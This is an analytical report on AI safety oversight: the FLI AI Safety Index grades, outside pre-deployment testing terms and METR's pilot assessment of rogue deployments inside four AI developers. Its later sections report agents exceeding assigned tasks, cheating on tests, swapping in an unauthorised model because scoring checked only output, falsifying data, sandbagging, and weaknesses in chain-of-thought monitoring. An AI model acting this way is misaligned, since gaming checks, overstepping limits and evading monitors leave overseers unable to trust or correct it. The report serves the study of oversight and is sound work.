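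The index grades independent review of safety evaluations under Risk Assessment, based on whether outsiders "independently verify and critique the quality and accuracy of a developer's safety evaluations". These reviewers check tests the company has already run. The institute also collects information on who the reviewers are, what data they saw, whether they could repeat the tests, and whether they published without redactions.

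In the same domain, the institute asks whether "independent, unaffiliated experts are given meaningful access to test a model's safety" before launch. It judges the experts' independence by their affiliation and by how freely they can choose methods, access the model and publish. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all named outside testers, but the terms vary considerably.

These definitions are sensible, and separating review from testing is useful because a company can have one without the other. But Risk Assessment as a whole covers each company's current flagship model, in practice a publicly released one. In its notes on tests for dangerous capabilities, the institute says it focuses on external deployment because companies disclose too little about internal deployment. Anthropic's grading sheet therefore covers Claude Opus 4.7, although the institute elsewhere calls Mythos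 the strongest model available. Anthropic's staff had been able to use Mythos Preview since February, so the testing grade largely leaves out the model that mattered most inside the company.

The evidence on controls also probably had little effect on the Existential Safety grades. The institute writes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind scored above the rest only because of their research records and their support for outside researchers. The grades fit that explanation. OpenAI and Anthropic both got a D+, although OpenAI has described a working monitor and Anthropic's central logs are still a goal. Z.ai reported four safeguards for internal use and got the same F as Mistral, which reported none.

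Some reviewers are sceptical of monitoring. One objected that "detection is not prevention", mainly to criticise interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. In its summary, the institute also applies this criticism to monitoring a model's chain of thought. The criticism is fair for monitors that check actions afterwards, but the indicator also covers limited permissions and human approval.

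### How much good controls are worth

Suppose that every indicator within a domain counts equally. The control indicator is one of four in its domain, and the domain is one of six, so it makes up 1/24 of the overall score. Moving from an F to an A on that indicator is worth 4 points, and 4 divided by 24 is about 0.17. The same calculation works for other indicators:

| Subject | Indicators | Share of overall score | Gain from F to A |
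|---|---|---|---|
| Internal monitoring and control | 1 of 4 in Existential Safety | 1/24 | 0.17 |
| Independent review of evaluations | 1 of 6 in Risk Assessment | 1/36 | 0.11 |
| Pre-deployment testing | 1 of 6 in Risk Assessment | 1/36 | 0.11 |
| Whistleblowing | 3 of 4 in Governance and Accountability | 1/8 | 0.50 |
| Endorsing a statement on superintelligence | 1 of 10 in Information Sharing | 1/60 | 0.07 |

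A gain of 0.17 would lift OpenAI from a C to a C+. DeepSeek would rise to 0.64 and Mistral to 0.50, and both would still fail. A company that went from nothing to excellent on all three indicators for control and oversight would gain about 0.39, roughly the difference between a C+ and a B-. Whistleblowing counts for more than those three indicators combined. There is some reason for this, since an employee may be the only person who knows that a control has been switched off, but readers probably don't expect it from a safety grade.

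Equal weights are an assumption; the institute doesn't require them. Moving from an F to an A on internal controls would add 0.67 if every reviewer had graded Existential Safety on those controls alone, and nothing if they had all ignored them. The reviewers' individual grades are confidential, so outsiders can't tell which case is closer to the truth.

### Gaps and mistakes in the evidence

The institute cannot verify what companies tell it, so it chose indicators for which public evidence could show meaningful differences between companies. It used the survey to fill gaps. This is reasonable, but it means a company's grade depends partly on how much it publishes. The institute concedes that it has trouble telling poor transparency from poor practice.

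Because individual grades are confidential, readers also can't tell how much the reviewers agreed. A D+ could mean that every reviewer gave a company a D+, or that one gave it a B- and another an F, which average to 1.35. The institute publishes some of the reviewers' comments without names. Confidentiality may help reviewers to be frank about companies they deal with, but the institute could publish the range of grades without naming anyone.

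The institute also wrongly states that OpenAI is the only company to disclose how its external tests relate to internal deployment. Meta answered the same survey question and, unlike OpenAI, reported that its tests were complete before broad internal deployment began. The institute doesn't mention Meta's answer when it recommends that OpenAI assess internal risks earlier. Anthropic and Google DeepMind left the question blank and received no such recommendation. Companies that notice this may conclude that it is safer not to answer.

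All nine entries on independent review read "Not Mentioned", and one reviewer wrote that Anthropic had "no independent audit and minimal external footprint". But METR had published a review of Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage risk in October 2025, seven months before the index's cut-off. That review covered models older than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic's entry is defensible if the indicator applies only to the current flagship model. It is misleading as a description of the company, because the indicator's definition covers a developer's practices rather than its work on one model.

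The survey's section on external testing was itself out of date. It asks about each company's most capable public model but lists GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and other older models. OpenAI and Google DeepMind said their answers covered newer ones. None of these mistakes changes the ranking much, but anyone citing the index on a particular control should check that company's evidence rather than rely on the summary.

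The institute publishes the grading sheets and survey answers along with the grades, so a reader who disagrees with the reviewers can use the same evidence to reach a different conclusion. For questions about control, the two pages of evidence are more useful than the grade.

### A grader that also campaigns

The Future of Life Institute takes a side on regulation. Its newsletter *Wrapping up 2025* (2025) presents the index alongside news of New York's AI safety law and the results of a creative contest called Keep the Future Human. In the index, the institute urges both OpenAI and Google DeepMind to align their public policy positions with their safety commitments. One indicator tracks how companies engage with proposed safety laws.

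Another indicator records whether companies have endorsed the October 2025 Superintelligence Statement, an open letter that the institute organised. The letter calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. The institute has an obvious conflict of interest in grading companies on whether they support its own letter.

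In practice the effect looks small. Under equal weights the indicator is worth at most 0.07 points. Z.ai is the only one of the nine whose chief executive signed, and it still got a D in Information Sharing. A few employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed, but none of their leaders did. The institute would lose little by dropping the indicator, and doing so would remove an easy objection.

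The institute's report already addresses some of these concerns. Outside experts volunteered their time to grade the companies, and the institute chose them for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest. Staff used the same search procedures for every company, and the reviewers graded against absolute standards. The institute also concedes that reviewers' backgrounds inevitably shape their judgments. These answers address bias from financial interests better than bias from opinions. The institute chose the reviewers and the indicators, and at least one reviewer leads an organisation that campaigns on AI policy.

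The Future of Life Institute says the index is meant to make safety practices visible and comparable, "creating reputational pressure to meet higher standards". It is hard to tell whether this works. The headline of Kulp (2025), *It's 'kind of jarring'*, singled out Meta, DeepSeek and xAI for their bad grades in the winter edition. Meta then revised its safety framework and rose from sixth place to fourth, while xAI stopped answering the survey and fell from fourth to seventh. Pressure may have prompted Meta's revision and discouraged xAI from taking part, but both companies may have had unrelated reasons.

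### What the institute recommends

The AI Safety Index's recommendations are more specific than its grades. It recommends that Google DeepMind establish who has the authority to make safety decisions, appoint an executive risk officer and submit to an independent audit. It recommends that Meta set up a way to audit its safety framework and strengthen its protection of whistleblowers, and that OpenAI make its risk thresholds measurable and enforceable by outsiders and commit to notifying the authorities when a model crosses one.

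The institute wants Anthropic to restore its earlier pledge to pause, replace qualitative thresholds with numerical ones, and treat prevention as seriously as detection. It wants xAI to build a substantial safety team, test its models' ability to do AI research, and tie its thresholds to binding safeguards. It also wants the four companies without a safety framework to publish one.

In its next edition, the institute can check whether companies followed these recommendations, such as whether Google DeepMind appointed a risk officer. The recommendations are less consistent on audits. The institute found no independent review at any of the nine companies, yet it names only Google DeepMind and Meta when it recommends an audit. It may have left out Anthropic because it credits the company with committing to third-party audits. In its conclusion, the institute reports that the panel wants external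 verification for the whole industry because self-governance is no longer credible.

### SaferAI's ratings and rankings of models

SaferAI, a risk management nonprofit, rates only the companies' published safety frameworks. In its 2025 ratings, no company did better than "weak". Anthropic scored 35 per cent, OpenAI 33, Meta 22, Google DeepMind 20 and xAI 18. Anthropic and Google DeepMind had done better in the first round, in October 2024. SaferAI updated its ratings again in July 2026.

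These ratings do not independently confirm the index, because the Future of Life Institute took the four indicators in its Safety Frameworks domain, and much of the underlying evidence, from SaferAI. Its own reviewers did only the grading. The results still seem quite different. In 2026 the reviewers gave Anthropic's framework a B-, OpenAI's a C+ and Google DeepMind's a C, while the index's written scale reserves "weak" for a D. The frameworks may have improved since SaferAI's 2025 ratings, or the index's reviewers may be more lenient. Both organisations are assessing documents.

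Unlike the index, rankings of individual models, such as those from FAR.AI and Artificial Analysis, compare how models perform or how well their safeguards hold up, usually through the same kind of access that customers have. Such tests reveal little about internal controls or outside oversight. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns that the index's scores, in turn, don't certify how safely a particular model behaves in use.

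The index's Current Harms domain includes HELM Safety, a Stanford benchmark that tests whether models resist harmful requests and avoid discrimination. Alibaba's Qwen model scored 0.98 out of 1, the highest of the eight models with results, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 0.97 and Claude Opus 4.7 at 0.96. But Alibaba Cloud has an F in both Risk Assessment and Existential Safety.

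## Outside testing before a model is released

Of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta named outsiders who had tested their flagship models before release. Z.ai told the institute that it had commissioned no such tests, and the institute found no details for the other four. Developers set most of the terms of these tests, including who runs them and what the testers may publish.

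### How a test runs

The developer first chooses testers, usually one or more for each type of risk. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI used SecureBio for biology, Irregular for hacking and Apollo Research for scheming. Testers can also decline. METR did not test GPT-5.5 directly because it was short of staff time and already working with OpenAI on a longer assessment.

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes three kinds of work by outsiders. In an independent evaluation, they apply their own methods to a capability such as hacking. In a methodology review, they check OpenAI's tests instead of running new ones. OpenAI chose a review for gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, because few outsiders have the equipment to retrain a model and see how dangerous it could become. The reviewers' advice changed the final tests, and OpenAI published its reasons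 for rejecting some of their recommendations. In the third kind, expert probing, specialists such as biologists try their own scenarios and score how much the model would help a novice.

Testers often receive a checkpoint, a saved version of a model that is still in development. GPT-5.5's testers received early checkpoints and the final launch candidate. A result from a checkpoint is less informative if the developer keeps changing the model. Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute that it made very minor changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro after the final safety tests and had not mentioned them in its public summary.

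The developer also decides which safeguards to leave on. Testing with the filters on shows how well the product protects the public, while testing with them off shows what the model can do if the filters fail. OpenAI had its biology and hacking testers do both. It also let several organisations read the model's chain of thought, which can expose sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test.

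Testers first sign a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI has published excerpts from its contracts, and they are stricter than its general description suggests. Testers may publish non-commercial research only if it reveals no confidential information and OpenAI has approved it in writing. Confidential information includes the contract's terms, the tester's own work and anything an unreleased model produces. "Unreleased" applies to individual versions, so results from an early checkpoint seem to stay confidential even after the finished model is public. Under one excerpt, the restriction ends after two years, except for trade secrets.

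Once the model is out, a tester can repeat the tests on the public version and publish the results without approval. But if OpenAI has fixed a fault in the meantime, the tester won't find it, and the public may never learn that it existed.

Most findings reach the public through the system card, the report that a developer publishes with a new model. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have the final say over their own cards, though OpenAI lets testers check its summaries for factual errors. Testers can also publish separately if OpenAI approves. METR did so, and wrote that "we did not make changes to conclusions, takeaways or tone" in response to the company's review. The developer decides whether to release the model, and nothing in the disclosed terms lets a tester delay that decision.

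### The terms for four models

The Future of Life Institute collected the terms for each company's flagship model as of June 2026.

| Model | Outside testers | Longest access | Payment | Control over publication | Before or after broad internal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | UK AI Security Institute, US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular, Gray Swan, FAR.AI | Two to three weeks | Offered to all; some decline | OpenAI must approve findings from before release | After |
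| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | UK AI Security Institute | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Tester may publish after Anthropic's review and possible redaction | Not disclosed |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis | Two to three weeks | Yes | Google DeepMind publishes its own summary | Not disclosed |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | Apollo Research, Irregular, SecureBio, Scale AI, HandshakeAI, Deloitte, Faculty AI, Frontier Design | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed; Meta summarised Apollo's findings | Before |

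The number of outside testers is a poor measure of how thorough the testing was. Meta names eight organisations, but it describes the work of four as a mix of testing and advice, such as help with designing experiments and interpreting results. Anthropic names only the UK institute, which did open-ended testing of Opus 4.7's hacking ability and a separate study of behaviour relevant to misalignment. For the second study, the institute could read the model's full chain of thought.

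OpenAI and Meta reported giving testers the deepest access, to versions without safety training or filters. Google DeepMind switched off the filters relevant to each tester's subject. No company reported letting testers retrain the model or work directly with its internals, the two deeper levels of access listed in the survey. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta limited how much testers could use the model, but gave them higher limits than customers get.

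Google DeepMind has disclosed the best terms for keeping tests private. It doesn't log testers' prompts or the model's answers, although some testers agree to share them. OpenAI offers the same on request when technically feasible. A developer that keeps the prompts can learn what a tester looks for, and could train its next model to do well on them.

### What newer system cards add

All four companies' disclosures are now several months old, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both released newer flagship models. The main change at Anthropic is that METR now tests its models' ability to automate AI research. In its June 2026 system card, Anthropic wrote that METR's results were consistent with its view that Mythos 5 remained well below the level of Anthropic's engineers. It reported the same agreement in the September card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, adding that the model's effect on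 the pace of its research was in line with current trends. Such a test couldn't have settled whether Anthropic had met its threshold for automated research, because the company based its November announcement on future models.

METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* also lists evaluations in partnership with the developers of GPT-5.6 Sol in June and Claude Opus 5.5 in September. So METR has resumed testing individual OpenAI models after missing GPT-5.5.

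The UK institute and Apollo Research were among the outside testers of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September. Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* summarises their results. The institute found that in a minority of cases Astra went beyond its task even when the testers had made the limits explicit, including by carrying out simulated attacks on software that others rely on. Apollo found that Astra falsified data much less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. In the system card, OpenAI acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. It released the model anyway, and added monitoring for misalignment, similar to what it does internally, whenever customers' copies of Astra use tools.

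### The two government institutes

Britain's AI Security Institute, set up in 2023, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, both tested GPT-5.5's abilities in hacking, biology and chemistry, along with its safeguards. The UK institute also saw the design of OpenAI's monitoring system for the safeguards and the reasoning of the monitoring models. This is unusually close to testing a control, but the control seems to have been aimed at misuse by customers, not at a misaligned model inside the company. OpenAI lists both institutes as having no financial ties to it. It gives every outside tester free use of its models but doesn't consider this a financial incentive.

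The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* says the UK body's mission is to give governments evidence about how safe these systems are. The institute's findings can lead a developer to fix something or a minister to ask questions, but they can't stop a release or oblige the company to reply. Some findings never become public, and OpenAI says the two institutes sometimes prefer this.

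Even the UK institute's access to models is voluntary, and in September 2026 the institute lost some of that access. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, reports that Anthropic declined to let the institute test Mythos 5.1 before release. On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The White House had reportedly asked both companies not to share these models with the institute until US authorities had tested them, according to Kelly (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. The official reason, according to Stan (2026) in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, was to make sure that US systems were secure before partners received the models.

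The administration reversed its request in October, according to a Telegraph report published by The Straits Times as *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The institute's access had therefore depended on a foreign government for several weeks, and taking no money from developers had not protected that access.

CAISI can't block a release either, but the government has found other ways to restrict models. CNBC's report *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) says that officials had begun to decide which companies could use the newest models and had asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. However, a White House official told CNBC that the government doesn't approve releases. A worrying result from CAISI could therefore lead to restrictions, but no published rule specifies which results would lead to which restrictions.

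### How companies respond to outside findings

*Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in November 2026, is the most systematic attempt so far to find out whether companies act on outside evaluators' findings. Stephen Casper and three colleagues collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. They classified 211 of the reports' 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models as adverse, meaning they concerned an identifiable model or developer and might indicate a credible safety hazard under developers' own frameworks.

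Of the adverse findings, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk. For 154 of these (86 per cent), the researchers found no specific and proportionate response from the company. A response counted only if the company publicly documented a particular mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly attributed it to the finding. OpenAI's extra monitoring for Astra, which came too late for the study, would count only if OpenAI had named an outside finding as a reason for it.

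The researchers also looked for effects on policy. They found some for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one involved binding action.

The 86 per cent of serious findings counted as having no response include any that a company fixed quietly, or announced it had fixed without crediting anyone, so the figure doesn't show that companies ignored them all. This probably affects pre-deployment testing more than most research, since a tester under a non-disclosure agreement may report a fault that the developer fixes before launch without mentioning it. If the finding stays confidential, neither the fault nor the fix can enter the sample. The sample also isn't limited to pre-deployment tests, and a company may have little reason to answer an academic paper about a model it has already replaced.

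The study could also count mitigations that didn't work, because its definition requires only that a mitigation be documented. It does show that outsiders usually can't trace a serious finding to a fix. Companies could change that with little effort by recording what they did about each finding, much as OpenAI did with the recommendations on gpt-oss. The Belfer Center study goes further and recommends formal procedures for response, verification and follow-up, based on those for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance.

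### Expertise, second methods and early warning

Frontier Model Forum (2025), the industry's joint safety body, expects outside assessments to add expertise that developers lack, confirm safety claims and make the methods more independent. Independence seems the most valuable of these. A company that designs a test, runs it and interprets the result can make the same mistake at every stage, and an outsider with a different test might catch it. For the same reason, METR's agreement with Anthropic about automated research is worth more than a second internal test would be.

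Testing can also reveal faults while the developer can still change the model or add safeguards. The UK institute's finding about Astra was useful to customers who were about to give the model access to their software, even though it didn't prevent the release.

These benefits depend on good tests. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots. An agent that works alone for hours needs longer and more realistic tests, which are harder to fit into three weeks. Models may also detect that they are being tested, so Meta had Apollo check whether Muse Spark did.

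### Testing that comes too late

A warning before public release can come too late for staff who already use the model, as it would have with GPT-5.5. OpenAI could fix this fairly easily by finishing its outside tests before broad internal use, as Meta did, though this would delay its own work somewhat.

Testing a model earlier still wouldn't show outside testers how its developer operates. Most outside evaluations so far have given no access to developers' live internal systems. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) explains that without this access, evaluators have difficulty judging whether a developer's safeguards and practices are good enough. Apollo's case for placing evaluators inside companies starts from similar limits.

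### Dependence on the developer

Critics also object that testers depend too much on the companies they test. According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), developers largely control what gets assessed, who assesses it, who pays, what becomes public and how people interpret the results. The contracts and survey answers support most of this, though OpenAI lets independent evaluators use their own methods.

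There are also few outside testers. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* maps 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards and finds that 68 per cent were internal. Different companies use the same outside testers, and developers fund some of them. Apollo tested three of the four models in the table above, so if its methods miss a problem, three companies may miss it.

In reply, OpenAI states that "no payment is ever contingent on the results", and Google DeepMind says it has measures to ensure the same. OpenAI adds that testers need stable funding and that some of them decline its money. This is a good answer to the worry that a tester could earn more by finding less, but it doesn't address the tester's interest in being hired again. A company that dislikes a report can pay for it in full and hire someone else for its next model, and testers know this when they write. Even METR, which takes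 no payment from OpenAI, needs the company's permission to test an unreleased model.

Evaluators' own standards go further. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than a hundred signatories, rules out payment that depends on findings and any other significant business with the developer. The letter concerns evaluators who work inside companies, but the same conditions would make sense for pre-deployment testers. OpenAI lists only METR and the two government institutes as having no material commercial dependency on it, so it is unclear whether Apollo, Irregular and SecureBio have one.

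Control over publication may matter more than money. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) describes negotiations in which Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, for fear of revealing trade secrets. Both companies had publicly endorsed evaluators' editorial independence shortly before. The fear is reasonable, but information about how a model works can be both a trade secret and evidence of risk, and under the terms for GPT-5.5, OpenAI decides whether protecting the secret or disclosing the risk takes priority.

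*Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, a forum post by a writer associated with the campaign group ControlAI, makes the more radical objection that testing can make matters worse by moving the burden of proof away from AI companies. If outsiders have to find the danger, a company can treat their failure to find any as evidence of safety. That is a real risk when the testers had three weeks and a capped number of queries. But without the tests, the public would have only the company's own results. A better response is for companies to state in their system cards what the testers lacked the time or access to examine.

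## METR's assessment of four developers from inside information

From 16 February to 16 March 2026, METR, an outside evaluator, ran a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it study the models their own staff were using, without waiting for a release. METR published its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* on 19 May. The report runs to more than 300 pages, according to Neal & Leroy (2026), the law firm that helped METR negotiate the agreements. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have begun running without anyone's knowledge or permission, but could not have kept going against a serious effort to stop them.

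### Why METR assessed companies and not single models

METR had been planning such a project since at least the previous autumn. Its *Progress Report* (2025) for September to November proposed assessing each company "as an entity" and then combining the results into public reports on the whole industry. METR developed the idea from its assessment of whether GPT-5, or other models soon to follow, posed a risk of catastrophic loss of control.

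One reason to assess companies is that a model's opportunity to do harm depends on the company's technical setup. *Landmark new METR report* (2026), a video by 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that covers AI risk, makes this point. The same model could be fairly safe at a developer that limits its permissions and reads its logs, but much less safe at one that does neither.

The other reason is that an assessment tied to a release misses the earlier weeks of internal use, and would never cover a model that the company doesn't release. A periodic assessment covers whatever the company is running at the time. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June describes this approach as "much more promising" for misalignment than assessing one model when it goes public.

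If a model becomes available after a periodic assessment ends, it isn't examined until the next round. Claude Mythos Preview became available to Anthropic's staff eight days into METR's four-week assessment, and 80,000 Hours notes that METR doesn't say whether it tested the model.

### How the pilot worked

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including the raw chain of thought. Each also answered questions about what the models could do, how staff used them, how the company monitored them and how fast its AI was improving. Pre-deployment testers rarely get answers to such questions. But METR learned about most of the companies' internal systems from descriptions. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* counts tests of internal models as remote evaluations when the evaluator reaches the model only through an interface.

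METR then wrote a private report for each company. Each company decided which non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR based the public report on those facts, its own tests and published sources. A week before planned publication, METR sent all four companies a draft. It made minor edits in response to their comments, for accuracy or to add information, but the companies had no right to approve the report.

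In the pilot, a company could withhold facts but could not change METR's judgment of them. Outside testers of GPT-5.5, by contrast, needed OpenAI's approval to publish findings from before the model's release. The pilot gave METR more independence than those testers had, though its conclusions are harder to check when some of the facts behind them are missing.

METR did some of its later work on different terms. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic had the right to veto their review. Anthropic redacted nothing. The reviewers had started before the company announced new terms for independent evaluators, and they expect different terms in future.

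### What counts as a rogue deployment

METR defines a rogue deployment as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. For example, the coding agent that was asked to repair a scheduling program might also start a second agent on some idle computers without permission. The second agent could still be running after the engineer has gone home, without anyone knowing about it.

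The definition doesn't require bad intent, or even harm. The second agent might only be finishing the repair. This is still a problem because people can't correct or switch off an agent they don't know about, and a more capable agent could use the same foothold for something worse.

METR sorted its evidence into means, motive and opportunity, a scheme that Delaney and colleagues also use. It concluded that all three were plausibly present for small rogue deployments.

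METR then considered how robust such a deployment could be to different levels of security and monitoring. It judged that the agents lacked the means to hide a rogue deployment of significant scale from an active investigation by the company, or to make one that would survive a high-priority effort to shut it down.

This limit is reassuring only if the company investigates, since a small rogue deployment that nobody looks for doesn't have to be robust.

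### The evidence on means

METR used six benchmarks, four of them its own, and eight open-ended challenge tasks. It combined these with what the companies told it about their use of agents and with public information about how AI performs in real work.

Agents did best on projects where they could easily check their progress. On these, they completed software work that would take human experts days or weeks. For example, METR and the research group Epoch AI built a benchmark called MirrorCode, in which an agent must recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing the original code. Agents could complete some MirrorCode tasks that would take a person weeks.

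The agents were much weaker at strategic judgment, stealth and anticipating what an adversary would do. An agent would need these skills to keep a rogue deployment hidden, which explains why METR thought agents could start one but not make it last. 80,000 Hours gives an example of poor judgment in which Claude Opus 4.7 had four days, internet access and $5,000 to make as much money as possible, and made nothing in four runs. But running a business is a different task from hiding from a security team, so this result is only indirect evidence.

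An agent also needs access, which the companies provide by using agents in their own work. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, a summary by the advocacy group Secure AI Now, quotes Google as using AI assistance in "almost all work that involves writing code" and Anthropic as reporting that AI writes a large percentage of its code. The group says these agents often have permissions comparable to those of employees. An agent with such permissions could start a small rogue deployment using access its user already has.

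### The evidence on motive

METR collected 44 incidents in which agents went beyond their assigned tasks, deceived people, or both. The incidents came from public documents such as system cards, private reports by the companies, and METR's own tests. METR rated each incident on two scales, one for how far the agent knowingly exceeded its limits and one for what it did to avoid detection.

The count of 44 incidents is hard to interpret because nobody knows how many others went unnoticed or unreported, or how many sessions passed without incident. A company that looked harder for misconduct and told METR more about it would also add more incidents to the count. The test results are easier to use. On METR's longest tasks, agents cheated in at least 16 per cent of the runs that appeared to succeed. On one programming task, once METR had made it hard enough, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about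 80 per cent of attempts. These rates come from very hard tests and would overstate how often agents cheat in everyday work.

The 16 per cent also matters for the evidence on means, because passing a test by cheating does little to show that an agent could do the task. An evaluator who doesn't read the runs will therefore overestimate the agent's ability.

Most of this misconduct was aimed at completing a task or appearing to have completed it. 80,000 Hours describes a case in which Opus 4.6 was told to use the older model GPT-3.5 through a particular account, but the account had run out of credit. The agent noted that the scoring covered only its final output, so it found a free AI model online and used that instead. An agent that reasons this way might also take computing power it wasn't given, if that helped it finish.

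METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power, except in artificial scenarios. It put little weight on staged demonstrations of misalignment or on benchmarks that try to measure a model's inclinations. 80,000 Hours goes beyond this evidence when it says agents can run small rogue deployments "to pursue their own goals". METR's evidence supports a narrower worry about agents overstepping their limits to get work done. That motive would be enough to start a rogue deployment, but it would give an agent much less reason to keep one going for months. However, METR attributes the limits on such deployments to the agents' lack of skill rather than a lack of ambition.

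### The evidence on opportunity

METR found that the most advanced models relied on reasoning in ordinary language to solve hard problems. A model would struggle to plan something difficult without writing the plan down, so a monitor that reads this reasoning is likely to work. METR supported this with the models' results on four benchmarks when they could not reason first, experiments on how misleading their written reasoning can be, and information about the models' design. The companies also stated that they had not intentionally trained the reasoning to look legible. Such training could produce reasoning that reads well but no longer reflects what the model is doing.

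The monitoring systems in use varied in quality but had caught many instances of harmful behaviour. A METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic testing its monitoring and found weaknesses, but METR thought the models of the time would have had great difficulty exploiting them.

The evidence on opportunity is much deeper for Anthropic than for the other three companies. A member of Anthropic's staff had initiated the three-week exercise separately from the pilot, and METR did nothing similar at Google, Meta or OpenAI. METR had to rely mainly on what those three companies told it about their monitoring, so the weaknesses it found at Anthropic don't mean that Anthropic's monitoring was the worst of the four.

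This part of the assessment is also the most likely to be out of date, because the UK AI Security Institute later found that visible reasoning is becoming less necessary for hard problems. If that trend continues, a company will need other evidence that its monitors would detect a plan.

### What the companies could keep out of the report

METR is unusually open about its compromises. It writes that it did not design the pilot "to provide robust accountability", and its description of the terms shows where the companies kept control.

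| Stage | What a company could do | What readers would learn |
|---|---|---|
| Before it approved any non-public facts | Leave the pilot for any reason | Nothing |
| When it approved facts | Redact or anonymise its non-public information | A note, if METR judged the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions |
| During the week before publication | Comment on a draft | That METR had made minor edits |

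At the start of the report, METR says the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where noted. It acknowledges that this was a subjective judgment and that the report leaves out some interesting supporting details without marking the omissions. METR also set a fairly high bar for challenging redactions. Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgment that its conclusions stand, because they can't check whether a missing detail would have changed their minds.

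For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR later obtained a clearer right to reveal whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material. Readers could therefore learn how much they were missing, but Anthropic still removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* would also narrow the right to redact, so that a company could remove sensitive information but not a finding that was merely unfavourable.

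METR also left out some unflattering claims when they were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment. It gives its relationships with the companies as a reason, and does not mention dropping flattering claims by the same test. A careful evaluator shouldn't publish claims it can't defend, but if METR was stricter with criticism than with praise, the report makes the companies look somewhat better than the evidence did.

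The decision not to invite comparisons between companies probably hurt readers more. All four share one verdict, which partly hides poor monitoring at any one company and gives little credit for good monitoring. A board member or regulator who wanted to know which of the four most needed to improve would have to work it out from whatever details the companies had approved.

*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), written in a personal capacity by Ajeya Cotra, who led the work with Hjalmar Wijk, argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions and tell good evaluators from lenient ones. Cotra adds that companies learn about each other's safety work mainly from what is public, and that current publications are often too vague for one company to copy another's methods. By that standard, removing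 a detail can do harm even if including it would not have changed METR's verdict.

METR accepted these terms because it needed access that only the companies could give. It doesn't depend on them for funding, since it runs mainly on donations and refuses any from employees of frontier developers, although it uses large amounts of free computing credit on the companies' models. One reader commented under METR's summary that "The evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." That seems right for a first pilot that no law required, though a company that wants the public to believe its safety claims also needs an evaluator to some extent.

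### What readers can infer from the fact that all four stayed

METR calls the right to leave the assessment without any public record a silent exit. A company with alarming results might use it. Companies could leave until they approved the release of their non-public information, which was after METR had prepared its private report.

Suppose that sixteen companies join such a pilot, four receive alarming private reports, and two of those four use this option to leave. Of the remaining fourteen, two have alarming results, or about 14 per cent, compared with 25 per cent of those that joined. A company's decision to stay is therefore mildly good news about that company. But the published report understates the problem among all the companies that took part, and readers don't know that sixteen joined.

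In the real pilot, readers know that four companies finished. They can't tell whether a fifth started, though there is no evidence that one did. METR (2026) says that for work on non-public models, it tells only the researchers directly involved which developer they are working with, and that they use codenames. So most of METR's own staff might not have known about a fifth company.

The four companies' decision to stay is weak evidence that their results were reassuring, because staying had few downsides. Each could redact its own information, METR avoided comparing it with the others, and the uncomfortable conclusion applied to the whole group. A company with quite worrying results might have stayed on those terms, particularly as leaving meant giving up the credit for taking part. Still, all four accepted being associated with a public finding that agents inside their companies could plausibly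 have gone rogue, and it was not obvious before the pilot that they would.

The option to exit silently could have affected the report even if no company used it. METR knew that if it pressed too hard over a redaction, it might lose the company's participation and everything it had learned there. It acknowledges that its need for good relationships influenced both its decision to allow silent exits and its reluctance to contest redactions. The more accommodating METR was, the less readers can infer about the companies' results from their decision to stay.

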